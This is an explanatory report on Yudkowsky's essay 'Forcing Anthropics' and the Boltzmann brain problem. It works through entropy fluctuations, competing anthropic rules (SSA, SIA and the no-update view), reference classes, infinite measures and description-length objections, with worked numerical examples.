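# Yudkowsky's "Forcing Anthropics: Boltzmann Brains" and the choice between anthropic assumptions

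## Boltzmann brains and the rules for reasoning about one's own existence

*Forcing Anthropics* is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 7 September 2009. In it he asks whether your own experience can count as evidence between two theories when both guarantee that someone has that experience. He opens with a coin toss that fills rooms with a billion copies of you, then turns to a possibility from physics called a Boltzmann brain, a conscious system that forms by a chance fluctuation of matter and usually lasts only a moment. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who refuses to treat the rarity of an experience as evidence has no good reason to deny being a Boltzmann brain. A day later he argued the opposite case in another post, saying that treating rarity as evidence makes an agent inconsistent.

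Philosophers call this kind of reasoning anthropic. You make an anthropic update when you change your credence (degree of belief) because your experience would be common among observers if one theory were true and rare if its rival were true. Physicists made such updates, without calling them that, long before anyone wrote down rules for them.

### An ordered patch in a dead universe

Entropy, a measure of disorder, is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look alike from outside. Disordered states have overwhelmingly more arrangements than ordered ones, so a gas that moves at random among them drifts toward disorder and nearly always stays there. Ludwig Boltzmann, the Austrian physicist who did much to establish this account in the late nineteenth century, then had to explain why the entropy of the world around us is so low when high entropy is so much more probable.

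Boltzmann ended an 1895 reply to British critics, reprinted in his collected papers, *Wissenschaftliche Abhandlungen* (1909), with an idea he credited to "my old assistant, Dr. Schuetz" (Ignaz Schütz). The idea assumes that the universe as a whole is, and always will be, in thermal equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. Any given region is very unlikely to stray far from equilibrium, but the larger the universe, the more likely it is that some region will. In a large enough universe, a patch as ordered as ours is unsurprising, and living things find themselves in one because life exists only in such patches. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, the cosmologist Sean Carroll (2017) calls this arguably the first application of the anthropic principle in modern science. He also notes that Boltzmann had a simpler suggestion, which physicists now generally prefer, that our universe started in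 a very improbable state.

In 1931, the British astronomer Arthur Eddington found a flaw in the idea that the order we observe arose by chance. Life does not need an ordered region the size of a galaxy, and chance would most likely produce only as much order as life needs. A universe with mathematical physicists in it should therefore show the "maximum disorganization which is not inconsistent with the existence of such creatures".

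The arithmetic behind the objection is short. With entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant, the probability that a system in equilibrium fluctuates downward by an amount $\Delta S$ is

$$P(\Delta S)\propto e^{-\Delta S}.$$

If a box of gas holds $N$ molecules that move independently, the chance that all of them are in the left half at some instant is $(1/2)^N$, which is the same formula with $\Delta S = N\ln 2$. That is about one in $10^{30}$ for 100 molecules and one in about $10^{60}$ for 200, so doubling the size of the ordered region squares the chance.

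Now compare a brain with a universe. Carroll estimates that a brain, taken as at least $6\times10^{23}$ protons and neutrons, costs an entropy decrease of about $10^{66}$ in the cold, nearly empty space of the far future. The maximum entropy of the region inside our cosmic horizon is about $10^{122}$, and a fluctuation that put the whole observable universe in order would have to give up nearly all of it. So single brains outnumber ordered universes by roughly

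$$\frac{e^{-10^{66}}}{e^{-10^{122}}}=e^{10^{122}-10^{66}}\approx e^{10^{122}}.$$

An ordered universe holds many observers, of course, and one might hope that they make up the difference. They don't. Carroll's most generous figure for the ordinary observers around all the stars we can see is $10^{124}$, and dividing by $10^{124}$ takes only about 285 off an exponent of $10^{122}$. (Boltzmann's own gas would give other numbers, just as lopsided.)

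Richard Feynman raised the same objection in teaching first-year students. If the order we see were a fluctuation, we should find disorder whenever we look at a part of the world we had never seen before, but we do not. In 2004, Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo extended this reasoning and concluded that if the only requirement is an observer, the typical observer is the smallest thing that qualifies, surrounded by equilibrium. The name "Boltzmann brain" first appeared in their work. Carroll explains that such a brain would most likely form piece by piece, in the time-reverse of the way it decays, rather than all at once.

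### Why cosmologists took the problem up again

For most of the twentieth century, the Boltzmann brain problem applied only to a discarded theory. Cosmologists expected the expanding universe either to collapse long before a brain could fluctuate into existence or to thin out until it held nothing to make one from. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a constant vacuum energy, which is energy in empty space that expansion does not dilute. If that is right, the universe will approach de Sitter space, which is empty and expands forever at a steady exponential rate.

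Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that an observer in de Sitter space would detect thermal radiation. In *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008), De Simone, Guth and colleagues put its temperature for our universe at $2.3\times10^{-30}$ kelvin. Even at this very low temperature, thermal radiation that lasts forever recreates Boltzmann's scenario. In any region that expands along with the universe, the number of ordinary observers who will ever live is finite, while the number of Boltzmann brains grows without limit. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind warned about fluctuations in eternal de Sitter space in 2002.

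The number of Boltzmann brains depends mainly on how long the universe lasts and whether it fluctuates at all, and physicists disagree about both. How one defines a brain hardly affects the count. Carroll compares two toy universes of the same volume and finds that one ending at about the present age of ours, $10^{18}$ seconds, should contain essentially no Boltzmann brains, while one lasting $e^{10^{122}}$ seconds should contain about $e^{10^{122}}$ of them.

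Don Page proposed that our vacuum is unstable and will decay within about 20 billion years, before Boltzmann brains can outnumber ordinary observers. String theory provides a more recent reason to doubt that the universe will last long enough for this to happen. Mitchell Porter, in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 restatement, *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains*, points to the "swampland" programme, which tries to identify the universes that a theory of quantum gravity forbids. Long-lived de Sitter space may be among them. Porter calls the programme controversial, since the picture of string theory that many physicists promoted in the 2000s includes numerous de Sitter vacua.

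The other doubt is whether the fluctuations occur at all. In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014) argue that each patch of de Sitter space settles into a vacuum in which nothing happens. "Fluctuation" can mean the spread of results that a measurement could give, which the vacuum has, or an actual event in which entropy falls, as when gas bunches up in a corner. A Boltzmann brain needs the second kind. The de Sitter vacuum is a stationary state, meaning that it does not change with time. A particle detector in it would click, but the vacuum contains no detector. They apply this argument to Boltzmann brains in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015).

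The argument holds only if the patch can settle permanently. This requires that disturbances can leave it, which in turn requires a larger theory with infinitely many independent quantum states. If the patch is a closed system with finitely many states, it eventually returns close to every state it has been in, and Boltzmann brains form again. Some approaches to quantum gravity imply that the patch is such a system. Carroll also concedes a loophole based on Seth Lloyd's work, which shows how to describe a stationary state as a set of alternative histories in which all sorts of things occur. Anyone who counts those occurrences as events will find Boltzmann brains in almost any cosmology.

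The philosopher of physics John Norton, in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain* (2015), is sceptical on more basic grounds. The theorem that a system must return near its starting point assumes a finite space of possible states, and the cosmos may not have one. A decaying brain could in principle run backward, but it doesn't follow that the reversed process can stop and then run forward as normal thought. Carroll relies on a weaker assumption than the theorem, that small subsystems explore all the states open to them. He finds this extremely reasonable, though he knows of no proof.

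So it is an open question whether our universe will make any of these brains, but Yudkowsky's question doesn't depend on the answer. Eddington and Feynman rejected the fluctuation theory because of what most observers would see if it were true, and Yudkowsky asks what rule makes that count against a theory.

### Three ways to count yourself

A credence is a number $P(H)$ between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly you believe $H$. Bayes' rule says how evidence $E$ should shift the balance between two hypotheses:

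$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}.$$

The new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds times the ratio of the probabilities each gives the evidence, $P(E\mid H)$. Everyone in this debate accepts this formula, but they disagree about the value of $P(E\mid H)$ when $E$ is "I am having this experience" and the world is big enough that somebody was bound to have it.

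Write $n_E(w)$ for the number of observers in a possible world $w$ who have exactly your evidence. The no-update answer holds that an experience is no evidence between two hypotheses if both guarantee that someone has it:

$$P(E\mid w)=1 \text{ if } n_E(w)\ge 1,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from the actual observers in your reference class. The reference class $R(w)$ is the set of observers in $w$ from which SSA treats you as drawn. It has to include everyone who shares your evidence, so $n_R(w)\ge n_E(w)$, where $n_R(w)$ is its size. Then

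$$P(E\mid w)=\frac{n_E(w)}{n_R(w)}.$$

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives each possible world extra weight in proportion to how many observers in it could be you:

$$P(w\mid E)\propto P(w)\times n_E(w).$$

Both names come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, defends SSA and rejects SIA. He presents SIA as an addition to SSA, in which one multiplies each world's weight by $n_R$ before applying the SSA fraction. The $n_R$ cancels, so a believer in SIA, unlike a believer in SSA, need not settle who belongs in the reference class. Bostrom also refines the unit of counting from whole observers to observer-moments, where an observer-moment is one observer's experience at one moment. Suppose someone spends two hours in one room, has their memory wiped by a drug, and then spends one hour in another room. At any moment in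 either room, their credence that they are in the first room should be 2/3.

SSA and SIA give different answers in a simple case. A fair coin flip creates one person on heads and two on tails, in identical rooms, and you wake up in one of the rooms knowing all this. Under SSA, the fraction of people with your evidence is 1/1 for heads and 2/2 for tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under SIA, tails gets double weight, so the odds of heads to tails are 1 to 2 and the probability of heads falls to 1/3. Not updating gives 1/2, the same as SSA.

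We can distinguish those two only if the people differ, so Bostrom gives them beards of different colors (his heads and tails are swapped here). On heads, the one person has a black beard. On tails, one person has a black beard and the other a red one. You look in a mirror and see that yours is black. Under SSA, the probability of seeing a black beard is now 1 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so seeing one raises the probability of heads.

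| Rule | Credence in heads on waking | After finding a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| No update | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Bostrom thinks the bottom row is incoherent. Seeing a red beard in the mirror would have proved tails, so seeing a black one must lower your credence in tails, and in that row it doesn't. SSA and SIA both pass this test, but SSA has the drawback that its answer depends on who else counts as someone you could have been. If the red-bearded man is replaced with a stone, seeing a black beard gives you no evidence about the coin, because you could not have been a stone, and your credence in heads goes back to 1/2. Bostrom admits that he has no sharp line for deciding whether a gifted chimpanzee would count.

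Applying SSA to Boltzmann's theory makes Eddington's objection quantitative. If the universe is a sea of fluctuations, only a minute fraction of its observers see an ordered region as large as ours, so the theory gives our evidence a minute probability. Bostrom remarks that the theory would end up improbable even if we began with 99.999999% credence in it. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar thought a follower of Boltzmann could reasonably reply that some large ordered regions will exist anyway, so our observations are compatible with the theory. This is in effect the no-update answer. Bostrom objects that it would make any theory of a big enough cosmos compatible with any observation.

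Yet SSA itself yields Sklar's reply if the reference class contains only observers with exactly your evidence. Then $n_R(w)=n_E(w)$, so the fraction is 1 in every world where anyone has that evidence, and the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. Bostrom proves more generally that, with this narrowest class, your evidence does not change the odds between any two hypotheses that both guarantee someone has it. He finds the definition attractive, neat and free of arbitrary choices. It also handles the bearded men without paradox, because looking in the mirror changes which class you are in.

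Bostrom gives up the narrowest reference class, which contains only observers whose experiences match yours, because of a case from cosmology. Two theories describe a universe so large that black holes occasionally emit deluded observers. In the first, most observers measure the same physical constants as we do, and only the deluded few get other values. In the second, most observers measure different constants, and only the deluded few get ours. Our measurements ought to favour the first theory, but with the narrowest class they favour neither, since both theories guarantee that somebody gets our results. Bostrom concludes that the reference class must include at least some observers whose experiences differ from yours.

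## The argument step by step, and the choice it forces

*Forcing Anthropics* opens with a puzzle that replaces a coin toss with a logical coin, a fixed mathematical fact you don't know, such as a distant binary digit of pi. You go to sleep. If the digit is 1, an experimenter creates a billion copies of you in green rooms and one in a red room. If it is 0, the experimenter creates one copy in a green room and a billion in red rooms. You wake up in a red room. How confident should you be that the digit is 1?

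Yudkowsky sees only two answers that might be coherent, 50% and a billion to one against. You had no reason to favour either digit beforehand, so the prior odds are even and the answer depends on the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Somebody wakes in a red room whichever digit it is. If that is all your experience tells you, both likelihoods are 1 and your credence stays at 50%. To get the other answer, treat yourself as one copy among $10^9+1$:

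$$\frac{P(\text{red}\mid 0)}{P(\text{red}\mid 1)}=\frac{10^9/(10^9+1)}{1/(10^9+1)}=10^9.$$

Your credence that the digit is 1 then falls to $1/(10^9+1)$.

This is SSA with every copy in the reference class. SIA gives the same odds, a billion copies in red rooms against one, because both digits produce 1,000,000,001 copies in all. The puzzle therefore separates people who update from people who don't, and can't separate SSA from SIA. (SSA with the narrowest reference class, which here contains only the copies in red rooms, gives 50%.)

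### From red rooms to random experiences

Suppose you answer 50%. Yudkowsky then asks why you don't believe you are a Boltzmann brain. His argument runs as follows.

1. On the no-update answer, it does not matter how rare your experience is, provided that somebody has it.
2. The random-experience hypothesis, on which a chance process generates every possible experience, guarantees that somebody has yours.
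3. That hypothesis is simpler than known physics.
4. Between hypotheses that account equally well for the evidence, you should believe the simpler. So anyone who does not update should believe the random-experience hypothesis.
5. On that hypothesis, almost everyone who has your present experience is about to vanish or see chaos. A believer should therefore expect chaos next.
6. That expectation is unacceptable, so the no-update answer is wrong.

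An ordered experience corresponds to the red room. Someone who answers 50% reasons that there is only one of them, and that this person exists and sees red whichever digit it was. The same reasoning applies to a person who sees a steady, legible world. Most chance brains would see something like static on a television screen, and very few would see words on a page. But someone who answers 50% can't reject the random-experience hypothesis on those grounds, because they have already said that rarity doesn't matter. Particular observations don't help either. Yudkowsky imagines a theory of gravity on which the world keeps branching and objects accelerate in every direction. This theory also guarantees what you have seen, because in some branches everything anyone has watched happens to have fallen down.

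Yudkowsky argues that the random process is simpler because it needs "only the barest sort of causal structure", while physics has to supply a whole universe. In a comment he offers an even simpler version, in which every experience happens "within the dust", so scattered matter already contains all of them. Several commenters disputed the claim of simplicity, since a short hypothesis may still do nothing to compress the data.

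To show what believing the hypothesis would be like, Yudkowsky imagines a friend telling you that the sky will not turn into green pumpkins and explode. The friend is right, makes the same prediction again, and is right again. You reply that a few of the brains sharing your present experience were bound to have an orderly next moment and you happen to be one of them, but in another instant you will sprout wings and fly away. No number of correct predictions can change your mind, because you see a longer run of them only as a rarer experience. Yudkowsky concedes that this position is "not quite a logical contradiction". He rejects it because it means giving up science and induction altogether, so his argument won't persuade someone willing to do that.

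You can lose the use of evidence in this way without believing anything as strange as the random-experience hypothesis. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki in effect give the no-update answer for cosmology. They argue that all we know for certain is that at least one region of the universe contains our data, and that only this should count when we judge a theory. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, reply with an example about coin tosses. If 1.5 million people each toss a fair coin 20 times, every possible number of heads from 0 to 20 will most likely come up for someone. Unless you assume that you are typical of the group, you have no grounds to expect about ten. In a large enough universe the same is true of every experiment, as Bostrom objected to Sklar. This route to Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a very large universe but no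 premise about simplicity.

Hartle and Srednicki also call it a fallacy to reason as if some process had picked us at random, when we have no evidence of one. Azhar and colleagues answer with five identical clones who wake in identical rooms. Each has a creation number from 1 to 5, given by the order in which the experimenter made them, and a second number from 1 to 5, drawn at random. No random process set the creation numbers, yet if all the clones bet that their number is 5, exactly one wins with either kind of number. If the experimenter clones every clone in the same way for 100 rounds, and a right guess pays \$10 while a wrong one costs \$1, 99.77% of the clones end up ahead with either kind of number.

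This reply gives some reason to doubt the 50% answer. Suppose all the copies in Yudkowsky's puzzle wake in the dark. A copy that considers itself equally likely to be any of them assigns a probability of one in $10^9+1$ to being in a red room if the digit is 1. When the light comes on and the walls are red, Bayes' rule gives odds of a billion to one against the digit being 1. Anyone who still answers 50% must reject either the equal probabilities in the dark or the ordinary use of Bayes' rule afterwards.

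Yudkowsky does not claim to have a finished reply. He wants to tell someone who believes experiences are random that, if this were true, most people would not have experiences this ordered, and that most of his own existence lies in regions where orderly processes produced him. But he doesn't know how to say this without "poorly defined concepts like 'number of real processes' or 'amount of real processes'", and he has the same trouble with "people", "me" and "future experience". When a commenter asked which side he was on, he replied that he meant to lay out his own confusion.

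### Worlds of different sizes

SSA and SIA both replace "amount of real processes" with a count of observers. They agree about the billion rooms, but they can disagree when comparing a universe full of Boltzmann brains with one without them, because the first has far more observers.

The following example is this report's own. World A has $10^{10}$ observers, all with ordered experience. World B has $10^{30}$ observers, all chance brains, and one in $10^{15}$ of them has ordered experience, for a total of $10^{15}$ such observers. The two worlds have equal prior probability and, for simplicity, everyone with ordered experience shares your evidence.

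| Rule | Weight of A against B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | $1$ against $10^{-15}$ | A by $10^{15}$ to 1 |
| SIA | $10^{10}$ against $10^{15}$ | B by $10^{5}$ to 1 |
| No update | $1$ against $1$ | even |
| SSA, with the narrowest reference class | $1$ against $1$ | even |

Only the top row gives the result Yudkowsky wants, strong evidence against a world where most observers are Boltzmann brains. SIA does worse than not updating at all, because it makes you almost certain that you live in B, where everyone with an ordered experience has it by chance.

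This depends on the size of B. If the ordered fraction stays at one in $10^{15}$ while B grows, the SSA odds stay the same, but the SIA odds shift toward B in proportion to its population. The SIA odds break even at $10^{25}$ observers. Actual cosmological models allow far larger populations. Carroll's long-lived universe has about $e^{10^{122}}$ Boltzmann brains. Even if only one in $e^{10^{100}}$ of them shared your experience, those brains would still vastly outnumber the $10^{124}$ ordinary observers in his highest count.

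A commenter on the 2009 post suspected that anthropic reasoning, which looks as if it helps against Boltzmann brains, "might well make it worse". The comment gives no calculation, but the SIA row shows one way it could be right. In 2026, a commenter on *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains* wrote that you are more likely to be you, rather than someone else, in a universe with few people, yet most of the people you could be live in crowded ones. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Boltzmann brains* (2026) holds that ordered experience weighs against a universe of mostly disordered observers "under most systems of anthropic reasoning". That is true of SSA with a wide reference class, but it fails for SIA, one of the main systems, whenever the crowded world is big enough.

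Even the no-update row depends on size. If each of $n$ observers independently has a chance $p$ of having exactly your experience, the probability that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

While $np$ is small, this probability is roughly $np$, so it grows with the population, as the SIA weight does. It levels off at 1 only when the world is so big that someone in it almost certainly has your experience. The statistician Radford Neal proposed a rule of this kind, in which you condition on everything you know, including that someone with your exact experiences exists. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, likes its simplicity but points out that in a sufficiently big multiverse the probability is 1 on every theory, so the rule can't favor one theory over another.

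Azhar and colleagues take a middle course by using the SIA formula within a theory but not between rival theories. When a single theory allows several possible universes, they weight each by the number of observers in it who share your subjective state, meaning everything you believe about yourself and your surroundings. They don't do this between rival theories, because a theory could then gain a high probability just by adding an assumption that it produces a colossal number of observers. So if one theory makes A and B equally likely outcomes, their method favours B by $10^5$ to 1. If A and B belong to different theories, B gets no extra weight, and they compare the theories by what each predicts you will observe next. Azhar and colleagues, too, reject theories on which Boltzmann brains predominate.

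So far every observer in a given world has been of one kind. Suppose World C contains all the observers of B plus the $10^{10}$ ordinary observers of A. Before you take account of your ordered experience, the odds in C that you are a chance brain are $10^{20}$ to 1. Order cuts them by a factor of $10^{15}$, which leaves $10^{5}$ to 1. SSA and SIA both give this figure, because within one world each spreads credence evenly over the people who share your evidence. Order can thus be excellent evidence against being a Boltzmann brain and still leave you nearly certain that you are one. Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, makes the same point about cosmology, that if the universe is large enough, the vast majority of the beings in your exact subjective state are Boltzmann brains. To avoid concluding that you are probably one of them, you need a reason to think that you don't live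 in C. As Tomasik explains, spreading credence evenly over indistinguishable observers lets you infer where you probably are within a given multiverse, but not which multiverse is real. Wide SSA does give you a reason, because it favours A over C by about $10^{15}$ to 1.

### Is SSA the right rule?

There is a serious case for SIA over SSA, which is inconvenient for Yudkowsky's conclusion. Stuart Armstrong, who has written widely on anthropic reasoning, devised an example that runs roughly like this. Ten people wake in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. A fair coin is then flipped. On heads the nine in blue are killed, and on tails the one in red is killed. You survive. Your credence that your jacket is red was 1/10 before the flip, and it stays at 1/10 because each colour had an even chance of survival. Now suppose instead that only the person in red is created on heads, and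 only the nine in blue are created on tails. SIA still gives 1/10, but SSA gives 1/2. It is hard to see why it should matter whether the other people died an hour ago or never existed.

The usual objection to SIA is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Two theories fit the physical evidence equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists that they needn't run the experiment that would decide between them, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. World B's advantage in the table is the same result on a smaller scale. But SSA is presumptuous too. If the extra observers all know that they are somewhere other than Earth, SIA gives the larger universe no advantage for having them, while a believer in SSA tells the physicists, with the same confidence, that the universe is the smaller one.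 Yudkowsky's conclusion has this form, since a cosmology is rejected because of observers who plainly aren't having your experience.

The reasoning that lets wide SSA reject the Boltzmann brains also favours solipsism. Perhaps only one of A's $10^{10}$ observers has your exact evidence. If so, under wide SSA that evidence favours a world in which you are the only observer over A by $10^{10}$ to 1. One can give solipsism a very low prior to counter this.

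*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* goes further and argues that every rival of SIA must accept the doomsday argument, according to which humanity is likely to end sooner because that would make our place in history less unusual. These arguments don't prove SIA, which has a serious problem with infinities, but they do mean that someone can have good reasons to answer "a billion to one" and still find that ordered experience favours World B.

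### Who counts as someone you might have been

Wide SSA supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only if Boltzmann brains belong in your reference class. A LessWrong post, *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)*, argues that they needn't. Bostrom requires the class to include everyone whose experience feels exactly like yours, because you might be any of them. The post replies that two brains in the same physical state can have different evidence. Your beliefs about Barack Obama are about him because he helped cause them. A brain that formed out of chaos has no such connection to him, so it has no beliefs about him and cannot know what you know. This argument relies on externalism, the theory of meaning that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to argue that we are not brains in vats.

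Commenters answered that neither brain can reason from a difference it can't detect. One added that a Boltzmann brain following this advice would exclude itself from its own reference class and conclude that it could not be itself. The post's author replied that such a brain isn't following any advice, since it is no more reasoning about cosmology than a rock is playing tic-tac-toe. Even if that is right, the objection survives in another form, because you want to know which of the two you are and the proposal assumes the answer. The author accepts this, because the post aims to save cosmological theories from refutation, not to defeat the sceptic. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, lists externalism among the existing responses and finds serious difficulties in all of them.

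Leaving Boltzmann brains out of the reference class would undo Yudkowsky's update. World C's reference class would then contain only the $10^{10}$ ordinary observers, who all have ordered experience. The fraction of observers with ordered experience would rise from about $10^{-15}$ to 1, so ordered experience would no longer favor A under SSA. You would have no reason to think you were a Boltzmann brain, but your ordered experience would be no evidence against a cosmology full of them.

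Yudkowsky's argument needs a reference class that includes the brains that see static, because those brains make ordered experience rare. If the class includes only the brains that Bostrom's requirement covers, it is the narrowest class, and SSA yields no conclusion. Bostrom's black hole case shows that some observers with different experiences must count, but those observers were deluded about the value of a physical constant, which is very different from briefly seeing static. Yudkowsky admits in the 2009 post that he doesn't know what makes a process "something I might have been", and the size of his update depends on the answer.

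### When the numbers are infinite

All these comparisons assume finite populations. Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, observe that in many scenarios with a universe of infinite size or duration, Boltzmann brains are infinitely more common than people who arose in the ordinary way. If there are also infinitely many ordinary people, it is no longer clear what "more common" means, because the fraction who are ordinary depends on the order in which everybody is listed. If one ordinary person follows every thousand Boltzmann brains, the fraction settles at 1/1001, but if the same population is listed with a thousand ordinary people after every Boltzmann brain, it settles at 1000/1001.

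Restricting the count to people with exactly your experience doesn't help. As *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* points out, a spatially infinite universe has infinitely many of them whether you live on a planet or are a Boltzmann brain. SIA gives any world with infinitely many copies of you infinitely more weight than any finite world, but gives no way to compare the infinite ones. If a coin toss decides whether to create an infinite set of copies once or twice, SIA gives no clear answer about the coin. The no-update answer avoids this problem because it depends only on whether at least one observer has your experience.

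Cosmologists call this the measure problem. De Simone and colleagues explain that an eternally inflating multiverse, which produces new regions without end, yields predictions only after one adopts a procedure for regulating the infinities. Their scale-factor cutoff counts only what happens before space has expanded by a given factor, then lets that factor grow without limit. A different cutoff can give different fractions, because it puts the same observers in a different order. Azhar and colleagues confine their argument to universes of finite volume, but expect it to extend to infinite ones once someone supplies a measure. Yudkowsky's "amount of real processes" would have to serve as that measure in an infinite universe, and he had no definition of it.

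## Objections to the argument, from the 2009 comments to 2026

Counting observers matters only if the random-experience hypothesis is worth considering. Yudkowsky thinks it is because he considers it simpler than physics, but several early readers of *Forcing Anthropics* disagreed.

### Is a random process simple?

One commenter set the argument out in numbered steps and objected to the claim of simplicity. The objection relies on minimum description length, a form of Occam's razor that scores a hypothesis by the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to state your observations given the hypothesis. A program that generates every possible experience is very short, but it doesn't shorten the description of yours. If your experience takes up a million bits, specifying which of the program's outputs is yours also takes a million bits. Physics takes longer to write down, but it shortens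 the description of nearly everything you observe.

Another commenter argued that "the universe generates experiences at random" isn't a hypothesis about what you see until you specify which output is yours, and that this takes such a long description that the hypothesis isn't worth considering. A reader, pengvado, replied that you could list your observations and add that a random generator produced them, but that the claim about the generator would then be superfluous.

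A third commenter used Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that gives every program matching your data a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. If you are a Boltzmann brain, the right program predicts order up to now and something unrelated afterwards. The shortest such program would run ordinary physics up to moment $N$ and then switch, so it would be longer than the program for ordinary physics alone by the number of bits needed to write $N$.

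Yudkowsky's answer in 2009 was that the random hypothesis fails only to explain why your experience is ordered, and someone who doesn't update has already called that question irrelevant. This is a better answer than it looks. If a hypothesis gives your data probability $p$, the most efficient code needs about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to state the data, and a penalty of that many bits multiplies the hypothesis's weight by

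$$2^{-\log_2(1/p)}=p.$$

Penalizing long addresses is therefore the same as penalizing rarity. In the puzzle of the coloured rooms, naming one copy out of a billion and one takes about 30 bits. If the digit is 1, only one address has red walls, with a weight of about $2^{-30}$. If the digit is 0, a billion addresses have red walls, and their weights add up to nearly 1. The odds are a billion to one in favour of 0, the same answer that someone who updates would give. The commenter who proposed the addresses seems to have suspected this, and asked, "Did I just use anthropic reasoning?" So description length does defeat the random-experience hypothesis, but someone who answers 50% can't use it without giving up that answer.

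The same idea came back in the comments on *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains*, which Yudkowsky posted on 16 May 2026. One commenter wrote that Solomonoff induction solves the problem because it takes more bits to locate a Boltzmann brain than a human on Earth. Another asked whether the enormous number of brains might not make up for that. The first replied that if there are $X$ of them, picking one out costs $\log_2 X$ bits, which carries a penalty of $1/X$:

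$$X\times 2^{-\log_2 X}=1.$$

However many brains there are, their number gives them no advantage as a group. The second commenter then worked out why they should be at a disadvantage. Earth is close to the orderly beginning of the universe, so its address is short, while a brain with your experiences forms only at some immensely distant time. It takes about 340 bits to name one cubic centimetre and one second in the history of the observable universe. At Carroll's rate of roughly one brain per $e^{10^{66}}$ such cells, the address of a typical Boltzmann brain runs to about $10^{66}$ bits. (A program could instead search for the first brain that has your experience, but it would have to contain a description of that experience, and the physics would again be superfluous.)

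World C is the mixed universe in which, under SSA and SIA, you should be nearly certain that you are a chance brain. If you weight by address, you should instead be nearly certain that you are ordinary. But this weighting also removes the evidence against World C. The commenter who defended Solomonoff induction would not confidently predict that the universe won't go on to produce endless Boltzmann brains, even if an observation tomorrow could settle the question. In his 2026 post, Yudkowsky concludes the opposite, that ordered experience is overwhelming evidence against any such universe.

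### Why would reality prefer short addresses?

Yudkowsky accepts that beliefs should favour simplicity. There are infinitely many hypotheses and their probabilities must add up to 1, so credence must eventually fall as complexity grows. This reasoning is for someone trying to work out which single hypothesis is true, so it does not apply to the view, popular in the thread, that every mathematical structure exists. "Why would a Solomonoff prior be out there in the territory?" Yudkowsky asked the commenter JenniferRM, who had suggested that we live inside one.

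One reply tried to get the weights from an even distribution. Take all $2^L$ strings of $L$ bits and run each as a program. A program of length $\ell$ that ignores whatever comes after it is the opening of $2^{L-\ell}$ of them, so its share is

$$\frac{2^{L-\ell}}{2^L}=2^{-\ell}.$$

The preference for short programs doesn't have to be a separate assumption, but the reply's author admitted that this does not explain why reality should involve a distribution over programs at all. The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs. For forming beliefs, any sensible choice of computer will do, since with enough data they all lead to much the same predictions. But if the weights are a fact about the world, the choice of computer must be one too.

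Wei Dai's proposal from the late 1990s, known as UDASSA (the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption), applies the weights to observer-moments directly. In its usual form, one part of a program describes a world and another part says where in it to find a particular experience, so each observer-moment gets a weight of

$$2^{-(\ell_{\text{world}}+\ell_{\text{place}})}.$$

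These weights have a finite total even when there are infinitely many copies of you, so UDASSA provides the measure that Yudkowsky's "amount of real processes" lacked. But it has serious problems. Of two people with identical experiences, you are more likely to be the one whose location is easier to describe, which many people find hard to accept. Nobody knows what the shortest programs are, so most statements about what UDASSA implies are guesses. Dai himself later rejected it. UDASSA also assumes the preference for simplicity from the start, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question.

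### What good would the belief do?

Some people sympathetic to UDASSA avoid the question by treating the weights as a measure of how much they care about each observer-moment. A commenter in the 2026 thread held that no observer-moment exists more than another, but cared more about the ones in simple universes and easily described places, and so went on preparing dinner instead of meditating on death. Yudkowsky asked whether someone who cared a great deal about universes where they won the lottery should expect to win it. He answered no, because "your preferences don't control what you see".

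The commenter replied that such a person wouldn't need an explanation for winning, because they had only ever planned for that case. Another reader pointed out that if the lottery had been rigged and a criminal investigation was about to start, the winner would badly want to know why they had won.

A more common version of the objection, which leaves out caring, is that the belief is useless. In the comments on *Forcing Anthropics*, one reader compared it to the belief that an evil genie invents everything you experience, which can't affect any decision. A later commenter, around 2017, said they would reject the belief even if given a very convincing argument that it had a 95% chance of being true.

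They are right about decisions. Suppose your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain is $p$, and that a Boltzmann brain gets the same result $c$ whatever it does. The expected value of an action $a$ is then

$$p\,c+(1-p)\,U(a),$$

where $U(a)$ is its value if you are an ordinary person. For any $p$ below 1, the best action is the one with the highest $U(a)$, so you should make dinner even if $p$ is 0.999. But the calculation works for every such $p$ and gives no reason to think that $p$ is small.

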